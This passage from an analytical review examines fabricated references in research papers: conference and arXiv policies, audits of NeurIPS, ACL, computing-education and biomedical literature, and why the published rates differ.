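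The count is more useful for ordering the queue than for deciding which papers to check. Reviewers can start with the papers that have the most candidates and work down for as long as they have time. The percentages won't carry over exactly to another venue, because a checker with more false alarms would flag three or four harmless candidates in more papers. A venue could calibrate its own queue by first reviewing a random sample of papers at each count.

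### What conferences did in 2026

ICLR (2026) checked the references in its submissions against several bibliographic databases and the web. It reports "a significant false positive rate" and gives the example of a non-English paper whose title the authors had translated into English. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references, then program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected (rejected without further review) every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

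ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions for all kinds of violations. It attributes the high number partly to the reference checks but doesn't report how many rejections came from them or how many flags were wrong. Without those numbers, other venues can't estimate the workload from ICLR's experience.

Ordinary reviewing doesn't catch all nonexistent references. The detection company GPTZero, which said it was working with the ICLR chairs, published 50 examples after scanning 300 submissions. One came from a paper that reviewers had rated 8.0 on average.

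ACL found many of its cases only after accepting the papers. Reviewers had already found nonexistent references in a number of submissions, which led to desk rejections. When ACL (2026) checked the final versions of accepted papers, it found more than 100 further papers that cited nonexistent works. Program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed the flagged references by hand, and ACL withdrew the acceptances, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. It later added that the affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process, so correcting the references was not enough to have a paper reinstated.

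In ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026), the program chairs identify the software as WisPaper and recommend that future conferences check references both at submission and before publication. Checking at submission would have spared reviewers and authors months of work on papers that ACL then rejected. The check before publication is still necessary because authors add references while revising.

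For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires each paper to include a section on how the authors used AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* only recommends disclosure for finding literature and formatting references, the two uses most likely to introduce a fabricated reference. A substantial falsehood produced by a language model "might lead to desk rejection", which leaves the chairs more discretion than the 2026 practice of rejecting every confirmed case.

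### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv publishes preprints without peer review, so it can't use a desk rejection in the same way. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors could lose the right to submit for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Hallucinated references are one of the examples. Others include leftover remarks from a chatbot.

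After the ban, authors must have papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. Accounts differ on whether this applies to all later papers or only the next few. According to TechSpot, moderators must first verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that Dietterich announced the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, and discussed it with *Nature*.

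arXiv's rule requires stronger evidence than ACL's. ACL treats a nonexistent reference as a violation whether a person or a language model wrote it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". A single invented reference may not meet that standard, because the author could have copied it from another paper.

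Enforcement may be the larger problem. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Manuscripts with hallucinated references were overrepresented among them, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got past moderation. The moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so the figure mainly shows how many arXiv would miss if it enforced the ban without an automatic screen. The same objection appears in a Times Higher Education headline, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

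### Journals and retractions

Many journals now screen submissions too, although they have more time than conferences and can ask for corrections. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), summarise what several publishers told the news site STAT. The *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no false references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying references, while PLOS was still exploring its options. None of these statements includes a detection rate, so the fact that *Science* had found no cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

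When a fabricated reference gets through screening, the journal may retract the paper. On 6 July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. The authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references, which they didn't check. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

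Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for sources, the authors apparently started with identifiers for real papers, and ordinary reference software would have retrieved the matching records. Even a simple screen should have caught the paper, because that many untraceable references would have put it near the front of any queue.

李 and 梅 describe two other retractions. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal withdrew a paper on fertility in Hong Kong, and the corresponding author gave up a post as associate dean. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. Tay mentions a machine-learning book whose publisher couldn't verify 25 of its 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly didn't exist.

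Most of these cases are flagrant, and retraction is still uncommon. When Topaz and colleagues published their biomedical audit in May 2026, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. They recommend screening before peer review, and correcting or retracting a paper when false references affect its conclusions. In a commentary published alongside the audit, Howard Bauchner of Boston University went further and argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat the fabrication as misconduct.

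### What researchers say they do

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses. Some questions applied only to people who used AI tools or had worked as reviewers.

| Answer | Share | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Copies BibTeX entries without checking them | 41.5% | 94 |
| Cites papers suggested by AI without reading them | 17.3% | 75 AI users |
| Does not thoroughly check references when reviewing | 76.7% | 30 reviewers |
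| Has never suspected a fake reference in a submission | 80.0% | 30 reviewers |
| Holds authors mainly responsible for accurate references | 91.5% | 94 |
| Strongly supports automatic checks at submission | 70.2% | 94 |

Most respondents (72.6%) get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, while 17.9% export them from publishers' sites. When they find a suspicious reference, 44.4% check it privately or ignore it, so the author and editor never hear about it.

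The survey is small and probably not representative. Xu and colleagues recruited people through social media and by emailing 300 researchers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. With only 30 reviewers, the 76.7% could plausibly be from 59% to 88%. Respondents may also have overstated their diligence, since 86.7% said they verified references but 41.5% admitted copying them unchecked. Still, this copying is common even if the true share is well below 41.5%.

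### The dispute over sanctions

Supporters of severe penalties argue that a reference is one of the easiest parts of a paper to verify, so if the authors didn't check whether a source exists, a reader has little reason to think that they checked the analysis. In Dietterich's words, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) calls the arXiv ban an obviously good idea.

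Some evidence from arXiv supports this view, since manuscripts with hallucinated references were more likely to fail moderation. But this is an average and doesn't show that any particular paper is unsound. Sakai and colleagues point out that the affected papers in their audit had been accepted for their substantive contributions. They oppose immediate penalties and think a request for correction is often enough when a paper has only a few fabricated references. ACL included Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) in the proceedings from which it had removed more than 100 papers.

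Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, also thinks the penalties are too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he compares the offence to speeding, which deserves a ticket but not "the death penalty". He agrees that people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references, but does not see such references as a sign of a failed or deceptive scholar.

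The survey complicates the argument from carelessness. If around two-fifths of researchers copy references without checking them, an unchecked reference doesn't separate unusually careless authors from ordinary ones. Whether the reference an author copies is wrong is partly a matter of luck. Supporters of sanctions could reply that penalties are necessary because such a common habit won't change while it has no consequences.

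Copying usually produces an altered reference to a real work, not an invented reference. The 16 papers with the wrong AugMix title all cite a work that exists. Sakai and colleagues describe a similar error in the Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar records for "Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning", which both omit the first author, Alex Ray. A wrong arXiv number for the same paper has spread to hundreds of later citations. Under a definition that accepts any reference to an identifiable work, none of the citing authors would face a penalty.

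The definition doesn't protect an author who copied the nonexistent "Distraction-based attack prompts" paper from Google Scholar. ACL's rule would lead to rejection, though arXiv's should not lead to a ban. Such an author did cite a paper without opening it, but so did many others whose references happen to be real.

Screening can also lead to wrong accusations. Tay checked 100 references from two academic search tools, and the checker marked seven as especially suspicious. All seven were real works with problems such as missing DOIs or a changed title ("Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen"). Acting on İlter's first audit would have produced hundreds more wrong accusations. A venue that only asks for corrections can tolerate a few such errors, because an author can answer them with a link. A false finding that leads to a ban or a retraction is much harder to undo.

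The penalty could depend on how many references are untraceable and how the author explains them. One untraceable reference with a plausible history, such as a Google Scholar record, would call for a correction. Several that the author can't explain are much stronger evidence that nobody read the list. This policy would let off some authors who used a chatbot carelessly once. Xu and colleagues found that about 89% of papers with an invalid reference had only one, so most cases would end in a correction.

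### Changing what authors submit

Venues could also make fabricated references harder to submit. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Diomidis Spinellis suggests that each paper include machine-readable data for its references, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. A program could compare these data with the agencies' records, then check that the printed references match. This would avoid most of the errors in reading references from PDFs. But many machine-learning papers have no DOI, so conferences in that field would still need another way to check references to them.

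Spinellis doubts that screening is worth doing, because he thinks most long reference lists serve little purpose. He notes that Einstein's paper on special relativity has no references. A long list used to show that an author had studied the field, but now anyone can generate one in seconds. He proposes that venues ask only for references that support a specific claim, and replace the usual review of related work with an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search.

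Shorter lists would reduce the screening work. With 15 references per paper instead of 40, the conference in the example would have about 750 references to review by hand rather than 2,000. But reviewers would have to judge whether the recorded search was thorough and whether its results support the paper's claim to be new, which takes more expertise than checking whether a cited work exists.

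## What audits of conference papers found

Most of this screening began in 2026, so earlier proceedings show how many fabricated references authors and reviewers missed without it. Several groups have audited those proceedings, and most of the audits found no more than about one fabricated reference per thousand. But a typical paper has about 40 references, so the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference is much higher, roughly 1% to 6% for most conferences in 2025.

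### GPTZero's published examples

The best-known figures come from GPTZero, which sells a reference checker called Hallucination Check. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and published 100 references that a person had confirmed as hallucinated. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in the text and 53 in a heading, but their table contains 51 different titles, so 51 is correct. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* also gives 51, while Ansari used 53.

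The 51 papers are 1.1% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. Shmatko and colleagues mention "hundreds" of such references and print exactly 100, so the list looks like a selection. In their table, 22 papers have one hallucinated reference, 25 have two, and the other four have four, five, six and 13. About 89% of the affected papers that Xu and colleagues found had only one, so GPTZero may have favoured papers with several. The list also lacks the reference to Brown and Wilson, which Xu and colleagues found in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, although that paper could be one of the 449 that GPTZero didn't scan.

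GPTZero's definition is broad enough to include errors that the company considers typical of language models, such as added or missing authors and paraphrased titles, so some of the 100 references point to real works. One gives the title of DeepFM, a paper on predicting clicks, but takes its authors, year and conference from a paper by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Another cites MuSR, a test of reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. In its notes, GPTZero matches 12 of the 100 titles to real papers.

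The company has a commercial interest in these results. According to Fortune (2026), ICLR has hired it to check future submissions. Shmatko and colleagues say that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but *CiteAudit* measured a detection rate of 72%. They also acknowledge a higher false-positive rate but give no figure. The 100 examples are more trustworthy than these claims because the table prints each reference in full and anyone can look it up. One affected research team confirmed that its reference was wrong. NeurIPS suggested, in a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), that some authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

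Ansari sorted the 100 references by their main fault:

| Main fault | References |
|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 |
| Mixture of real and false details | 27 |
| Real identifier that belongs to another work | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

Ansari coded the references alone over three days, working from GPTZero's notes, so the study was not an independent check of GPTZero's verdicts. The procedure gave every reference a second label, so all 100 necessarily combined at least two kinds of fault, which the study presents as a critical finding. The categories also overlap, because a totally fabricated reference usually has a plausible title that doesn't exist. Of the 66 totally fabricated references, 50 received that fault as their second label.

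Outsiders have difficulty telling a total fabrication from a garbled real reference. Ansari describes one reference, "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", as a total fabrication with a borrowed arXiv number. The authors who cited it confirmed the error and told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author, Mehdi Azabou.

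A month earlier, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues had reported in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of 300 submissions (17%) contained at least one hallucinated reference. If those 300 were typical, more than 3,000 of ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions would be affected. But the rate is unlikely to be that high across the whole conference. Esau and colleagues expected to find only hundreds of affected submissions, and ICLR desk-rejected 779 for all reasons combined, although the other 5,042 that authors withdrew could include some affected papers.

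### Searches of whole proceedings

Xu and colleagues ran the largest audit of whole conference proceedings, covering 56,381 papers from eight machine-learning and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using a title search and hand review, they found 739 invalid references in 604 papers. Of these references, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. The share of papers with invalid references was almost the same in machine learning (1.08%) and security (1.01%). The security conference NDSS had the highest share, at 2.56%, but this was only 18 papers. Some of the published breakdowns differ slightly from the totals (the venue table lists 738 invalid references), but the differences are too small to matter.

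Sakai and colleagues audited all 17,842 papers from the computational-linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. They reviewed the flagged references by hand and found 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference. Denny and colleagues examined 5,225 computing-education publications from 2021 to April 2026. A second person checked any candidate that the first could not trace, and they confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, one of which appeared in a journal.

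Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, which they don't name. They use the term "mysterious citation" for a reference whose title resembles no known paper and whose stated location either doesn't exist or holds an unrelated paper. When a web search was inconclusive, they checked the cited volume. They found mysterious citations in all four conferences' 2025 proceedings but found none in the 2021 proceedings. In one paper, more than half of the references were not at their stated locations, and searches for their titles found nothing.

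Checking the volume itself mattered for one mysterious citation, because a checker that accepted any web page with the right title would have passed it. The title appeared on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper, but the document had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers.

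Russinovich and colleagues audited accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. Their program looks up each reference in several bibliographic sources and searches the web if it finds no match. They report likely hallucinated references even in award-winning papers, and five or more in some papers.

The table compares these results and those from ACL's check of its own accepted papers in 2026. The NeurIPS share of references is based on an assumed 39 references per paper, the average in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

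| Audit | What counts | Affected papers | Share of papers | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | Errors typical of language models, including false authors | At least 51 of 4,841 | 1.1% | About 0.05% |
| Esau and colleagues, ICLR 2026 submissions | The same | 50 of 300 | 17% | – |
| Sakai and colleagues, 2024 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 20 of 7,236 | 0.28% | 0.04% to 0.11% for both years together |
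| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 | The same | 275 of 10,606 | 2.59% | As above |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020–2025 | Untraceable, or a real work with wrong details | 604 of 56,381 | 1.07% | 0.034% |
| The same, untraceable only | Not found in any major database | 486 of 56,381 | 0.86% | 0.027% |
| Denny and colleagues, 2021–2026 | Verifiably false bibliographic information | 14 of 5,225 | 0.27% | 0.026% |
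| Bienz and colleagues, 2025 | No similar title, and no such paper at the stated location | – | 2% to 6% | – |
| Russinovich and colleagues, NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | No such work, or a substantially different author list | – | About 5% have at least two | Usually below 1% |
| ACL's own check, 2026 | Nonexistent works | More than 100 | – | – |

The range that Bienz and colleagues report may overstate the share of papers with mysterious citations. They apply it to such papers in the abstract, but the figures in the results section seem to include papers whose only fault is a rephrased title. The proceedings are also small, with fewer than 50 to just over 100 papers each, so one affected paper can make up 2% of the total.

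### The increase in 2025

The audits that cover several years all show a rise in 2025, but the size of the rise varies. Sakai and colleagues found a ninefold increase over 2024. Xu and colleagues found that the share of affected papers stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose less than twofold, to 1.61%, in 2025.

The results from computational linguistics are strong evidence of a real increase in fabricated references. Among papers with a flagged reference, the share in which reviewers found a fabrication rose from 2% in 2024 to 14% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of all papers whose flagged references all turned out to be harmless rose only from 14.0% to 15.5%. That share should also have risen sharply if the checker had simply become worse at reading or matching references.

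Xu and colleagues found a smaller relative increase partly because their definition includes many errors unrelated to language models. They count real works cited with wrong details, and some untraceable references may be to internal or poorly indexed papers. Such references existed before ChatGPT, which explains why nearly 1% of papers were already affected in 2020. If the average for 2020 to 2024 is the normal background, about 130 of the 235 affected papers from 2025 would have been expected, leaving an excess of about 105.

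Xu and colleagues suggest that the increase came from AI agents that can write whole sections and their references with little supervision. The timing fits, but their data don't show how the papers were written. Bienz and colleagues found more direct evidence in one paper, where the web address in a reference ended in a tag identifying ChatGPT as the source of the link. That paper's authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar. All four supercomputing conferences required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, but none of the papers' authors disclosed using it for references.

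In computing education, Denny and colleagues found no fabricated references in papers from 2021 to 2024. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest source of cases, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of affected papers rose less, from three to seven, because some had several fabricated references. Denny and colleagues report that 2.3% of the 2026 papers were affected, which could mean either four of about 174 full papers or seven of about 304 publications of all types. These numbers are so small that the increase from 2025 to 2026 could partly be chance. The increase since 2021 to 2024 is much less likely to be chance, since all 14 affected papers in the field date from 2025 or later.

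### Why the rates differ

Some of the differences arise because fabricated references cluster in certain papers, and each additional one in the same paper raises the share of references but not the share of papers. Denny and colleagues found 30 fabricated references in 5,225 papers. If each had been in a different paper, 0.57% of papers would have been affected. The actual figure is 0.27%, because some papers contained several, including one from the UKICER conference with seven. Clustering was even stronger in İlter's second audit, where two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

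Sakai and colleagues stopped checking each paper once they had confirmed one fabricated reference, so they have no exact count. The total is at least 295, one for each affected paper. Their table shows 822 flagged references in those papers, so even if all of them were fabricated, they would make up 0.11% of the 741,656 references extracted.

Filters lower the rates further. Sakai and colleagues considered only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, so they would normally miss an invented article in an ordinary journal. Denny and colleagues' program couldn't link 73,968 references to an ACM publication, and they followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing-education venue. They never checked the other 73,064, or 64% of the whole collection, for fabrication. If these had the same fabrication rate as the rest, the true share would be about 0.07%, nearly three times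 the published figure.

The rate also varies by type of paper. In 2025, Sakai and colleagues found fabrications in 1.9% of main-conference papers, 2.2% of papers in Findings (a companion publication for accepted papers), 3.5% of student, industry and demonstration papers, and 4.0% of workshop papers. An audit that includes workshops will usually report a higher rate than one that excludes them. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 1.61% in 2025, which is much closer to Sakai's 1.9% for main-conference papers than to the overall 2.6%.

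But the gap between tracks had narrowed by the end of the year. At ACL 2025, 0.8% of main-conference papers and 3.8% of workshop papers were affected. At EMNLP, whose main submission round came three months after ACL's, the rates were 3.3% and 5.3%. The main-conference rate had quadrupled, so examining papers from a few months later can change a result more than examining a different track.

Rates may also vary by subject. At EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues found relatively high rates in papers on AI agents, on making language models more efficient and on languages with little training data. Some of these subject areas were new that year, and the researchers suggest that qualified reviewers may have been hard to find. Papers under review probably contain more fabricated references than accepted ones. In the submission round for EMNLP, 24% of the submissions that authors made public had at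 least one flagged reference, compared with 19% of the papers published there. However, only about a sixth of submissions were public, and nobody checked the flags by hand.

The largest differences between audits seem to come from their definitions. The clearest comparison is NeurIPS 2025, which both GPTZero and Russinovich et al. audited. GPTZero's list contains 29 papers with at least two hallucinated references, or 0.6% of those scanned. Russinovich et al. put the share at about 5%, roughly eight times as high. A 5% rate at USENIX Security would mean about 22 affected papers in 2025, but Xu et al. found only 11 in six years.

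Part of this gap comes from references that combine a real title with false authors. Russinovich and colleagues count these as hallucinated, while Xu and colleagues compare only titles and would usually accept them. Such references could be common, because experimental work cited by Denny and colleagues found that language models get authors wrong far more often than other details. GPTZero's definition also includes false authors, so its lower figure probably has more to do with the fact that it published only a selection.

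False alarms may account for some of the rest. Russinovich and colleagues call the references "likely hallucinated", and the procedure described in their abstract ends with an automatic web search rather than a manual check. Badalova and Mayr ran a small test of RefChecker, apparently the same tool, and it flagged about half of the correct references, though that test also counted milder warnings. The 5% rate is therefore less certain than the lower rates from audits in which people confirmed each case.

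### How many fabrications the audits missed

Xu and colleagues found no errors among 400 published references that their checker had passed, but this doesn't rule out many missed cases. If *p* is the share of passed references that are really invalid, the chance of drawing 400 good ones is (1 − *p*)^400. The largest value of *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

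So the missed share could be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, the 2.2 million references that passed would include about 16,000 missed cases, 22 times the 739 that Xu and colleagues found.

They justify the sample size by a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. These are standard choices for estimating something common, such as the share of voters who support a party, but the resulting sample is far too small for something this rare. If the checker had missed as many invalid references as it found, only 0.034% of the passed references would be invalid, and a sample of 400 would contain none of them 87% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the checker had missed no more than it found, they would have needed to check about 8,900 passed references and find no errors.

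The 16,000 is only an upper limit, and other evidence points to a smaller number. A title search would have missed at least 12 of GPTZero's 100 examples, because they have real titles. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references, 17 of which have real titles, but they had looked for such cases. If Xu and colleagues missed a share in this range, the 603 untraceable references would imply about 700 to 1,400 fabricated ones. That estimate excludes references lost during extraction or accepted because of a misleading search result.

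The results from Russinovich and colleagues suggest a larger gap. If 5% of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 have at least two hallucinated references each, that conference alone has at least about 530. Xu and colleagues found 391 at NeurIPS across all six years. Even allowing for false alarms and the broader definition, Xu and colleagues' count probably omits hundreds of fabricated references.

Comparing two audits of the same conference would give a better estimate of the total. If the audits find fabrications independently, the total is roughly the product of their counts divided by the number on both lists. For example, if one audit found 150, another found 100 and 75 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200. GPTZero and Xu and colleagues both covered NeurIPS 2025, but Xu and colleagues chose not to identify the affected papers, so outsiders can't count the overlap. Even with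 both lists, the estimate would be too low if both methods tended to miss the same kinds of reference.

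## What audits of journals and preprints found

Two audits that appeared a day apart in May 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, counted 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from a period of about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone. They also covered three preprint servers, but even for biomedical papers their rate is about 20 times that of Topaz and colleagues. The rates probably differ mainly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed ID, which an invented article doesn't normally have.

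### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues used the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives its size as 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The procedure, as CIDRAP and HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* describe it, had four steps:

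1. Extract the references from each paper's XML file and keep those with a PubMed ID. This left 97.1 million and excluded the other 23%.
2. Fetch the record behind each ID from PubMed and Crossref, and score how closely it matches the reference.
3. Put the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
4. Search PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for whatever remains. A reference found in none of them counts as fabricated. One that exists under a different identifier counts as a reference error.

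Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a research crisis in biomedicine?"), that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team used a language model to separate apparent fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, and independent human reviewers then checked the results. The system's estimated precision was 91%.

According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the validation used 500 records. If all 500 were references the system had called fabricated, the 95% interval for its precision is about 88% to 93%. About 360 of the 4,046 would then be false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. This rate is far lower than the false-positive rate of any checker in the HALLMARK benchmark. Most real references match their record in step 2, and the rest have several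 more chances to pass.

A procedure this strict may also miss many fabricated references, but the number is unknown because the validation did not estimate recall. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

The increase over time is steep:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
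|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

False alarms are unlikely to explain the increase. If the system made them at a constant rate, they would add about 1.5 to every figure in the last column. Subtracting that amount leaves about 2.5 for 2023 and 50 for late 2025, a 20-fold increase instead of a 13-fold one. The number of fabrications per affected paper also grew, from little more than one in 2023 to about 1.6 in early 2026.

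Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. The worst case that Topaz and colleagues describe is a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

Topaz and colleagues also report a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). These figures appear to count affected papers, because the average for the whole collection is 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz told 林, so a larger share of them would be affected even if each reference were no more likely to be fabricated.

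Publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers (1.6%) by the time of the audit. Many were only a few months old, so some corrections may have been in progress. In the meantime, the references can spread. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works, reports that other articles, including systematic reviews, already cite some of them.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it doesn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. That omission limits what the audit can show about harm to medicine but doesn't affect the count.

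### Estimating the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central, bioRxiv (a biology preprint server) and SSRN (a preprint server mainly for social science and law). They searched by title, so they could check references that had no identifier. After filtering and repeated extraction, 1.54% remained unmatched before a last search in Google Scholar. Many of the references still unmatched were real works, so treating them all as fabricated would have repeated the mistake of İlter's first audit.

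They therefore didn't try to label single references. They assumed that ordinary failures, such as unindexed works and garbled titles, would have continued at their earlier level without language models, and used a regression to estimate how far the unmatched share had risen above it:

estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before language models

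Suppose an archive receives a million references a year, and the search fails for 12,000 of them in 2022 and 14,700 in 2025. The excess is 2,700, or 0.27% of the year's references. Nobody can say which of the 14,700 are fabricated, and fewer than one in five would be. But the total can still be right if the number of ordinary failures stays the same, because subtracting the 2022 count removes them.

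Badalova and Mayr quote the resulting rates for 2025 as 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 1.91% in SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The estimate of 146,932, which Zhao and colleagues call conservative, is the total for the four collections that year.

### Whether the baseline stayed constant

The estimate depends on ordinary failures staying constant. The table shows how the excess in the invented example would change if they had not.

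| Change in ordinary failures since 2022 | Ordinary failures in 2025 | Remaining excess | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer | 10,800 | 3,900 | 0.39% |
| None | 12,000 | 2,700 | 0.27% |
| 5% more | 12,600 | 2,100 | 0.21% |
| 10% more | 13,200 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 20% more | 14,400 | 300 | 0.03% |

A modest drift can therefore remove much of a small excess. If the search had failed for 6,000 references in 2022, the effect would be half as large, so the result for each collection depends heavily on its final baseline.

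Ordinary failures could have increased for several reasons. Databases may not yet have indexed the newest works, which only recent papers cite. Authors may be citing more software and web pages, some of which get past the filter for non-academic sources. Authors may also ask a chatbot to tidy a reference list and get back real works with reworded titles. Language models would have caused those failures too, but the references would be altered rather than fabricated, because the works exist.

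Several findings suggest that drift isn't the main explanation. The share of unmatched references rose in all four collections after language models came into wide use, with the steepest growth from 2024. Within arXiv, subfields with more estimated AI-assisted writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields). Manuscripts with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. Database gaps would not produce this pattern on their own, but titles reworded by chatbots would.

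The names in the references are better evidence that the excess does not consist mainly of real but unindexed works. Zhao and colleagues found that the hallucinated references were less likely to name anyone with a real author profile, but when they did, those authors were more productive and more highly cited than usual. One would expect less prominent authors if the excess were mainly obscure reports and articles in small journals. A model that recombines familiar names would be more likely to pick well-known authors.

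None of this rules out a drift of 5% or 10% alongside a real increase, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than a figure such as 0.27%. SSRN's 1.91% also needs caution because law and the humanities cite many books, cases and reports that indexes cover poorly. A change in the mix of papers could therefore shift SSRN's baseline more than it would in biomedicine.

### What passes moderation and peer review

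By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of references in manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But 78.8% of the nonexistent references were in accepted manuscripts. If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained roughly 6% of all references and 21% of the nonexistent ones. Moderators would have had to reject many more manuscripts to remove most of the nonexistent references.

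Peer review also seems to remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The true figure may be lower if some of these were real works that the search had missed, because authors have no reason to remove those. If half of the references were real and all of those stayed, about 71% of the fabricated ones would have remained.

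Nonexistent references appear in journals of very different standing. Rates were markedly higher in the tenth of biomedical journals with the lowest impact and markedly lower in the top tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

### Why the two rates differ by a factor of 20

Topaz and colleagues report fabrications per 10,000 papers, while Zhao and colleagues report a share of references. To compare them, divide the first figure by the number of references checked:

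references checked per paper = 97.1 million ÷ 2.47 million = 39.3

fabricated share in late 2025 = 51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.013%

Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central is about 21 times Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025. Topaz and colleagues' rate that quarter was well above its average for the year, so the gap for 2025 as a whole would be larger.

The most likely explanation is the requirement for a PubMed ID. An invented article has no ID of its own, so it can enter the audit only with an ID that belongs to another work. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggests that, because few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, software at the publisher or at PubMed Central probably adds most of them. Loose matching may then attach a fabricated reference to the nearest real article. Authors can also introduce the mismatch, as in the retracted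 *PNAS* commentary that 李 and 梅 describe, for which Copilot had written the references from PubMed IDs. The audit did not count fabricated references that had no ID.

The excluded group is large enough to make this plausible. Of 10,000 references from PubMed Central in late 2025, 27 would be fabricated at Zhao and colleagues' rate. About 7,730 of the 10,000 would have a PubMed ID, and one of those would be fabricated at Topaz and colleagues' rate. The other 26 fabricated references would be among the 2,270 without an ID, or 1.1% of that group. That doesn't seem too high, since invented articles would naturally fall into this group.

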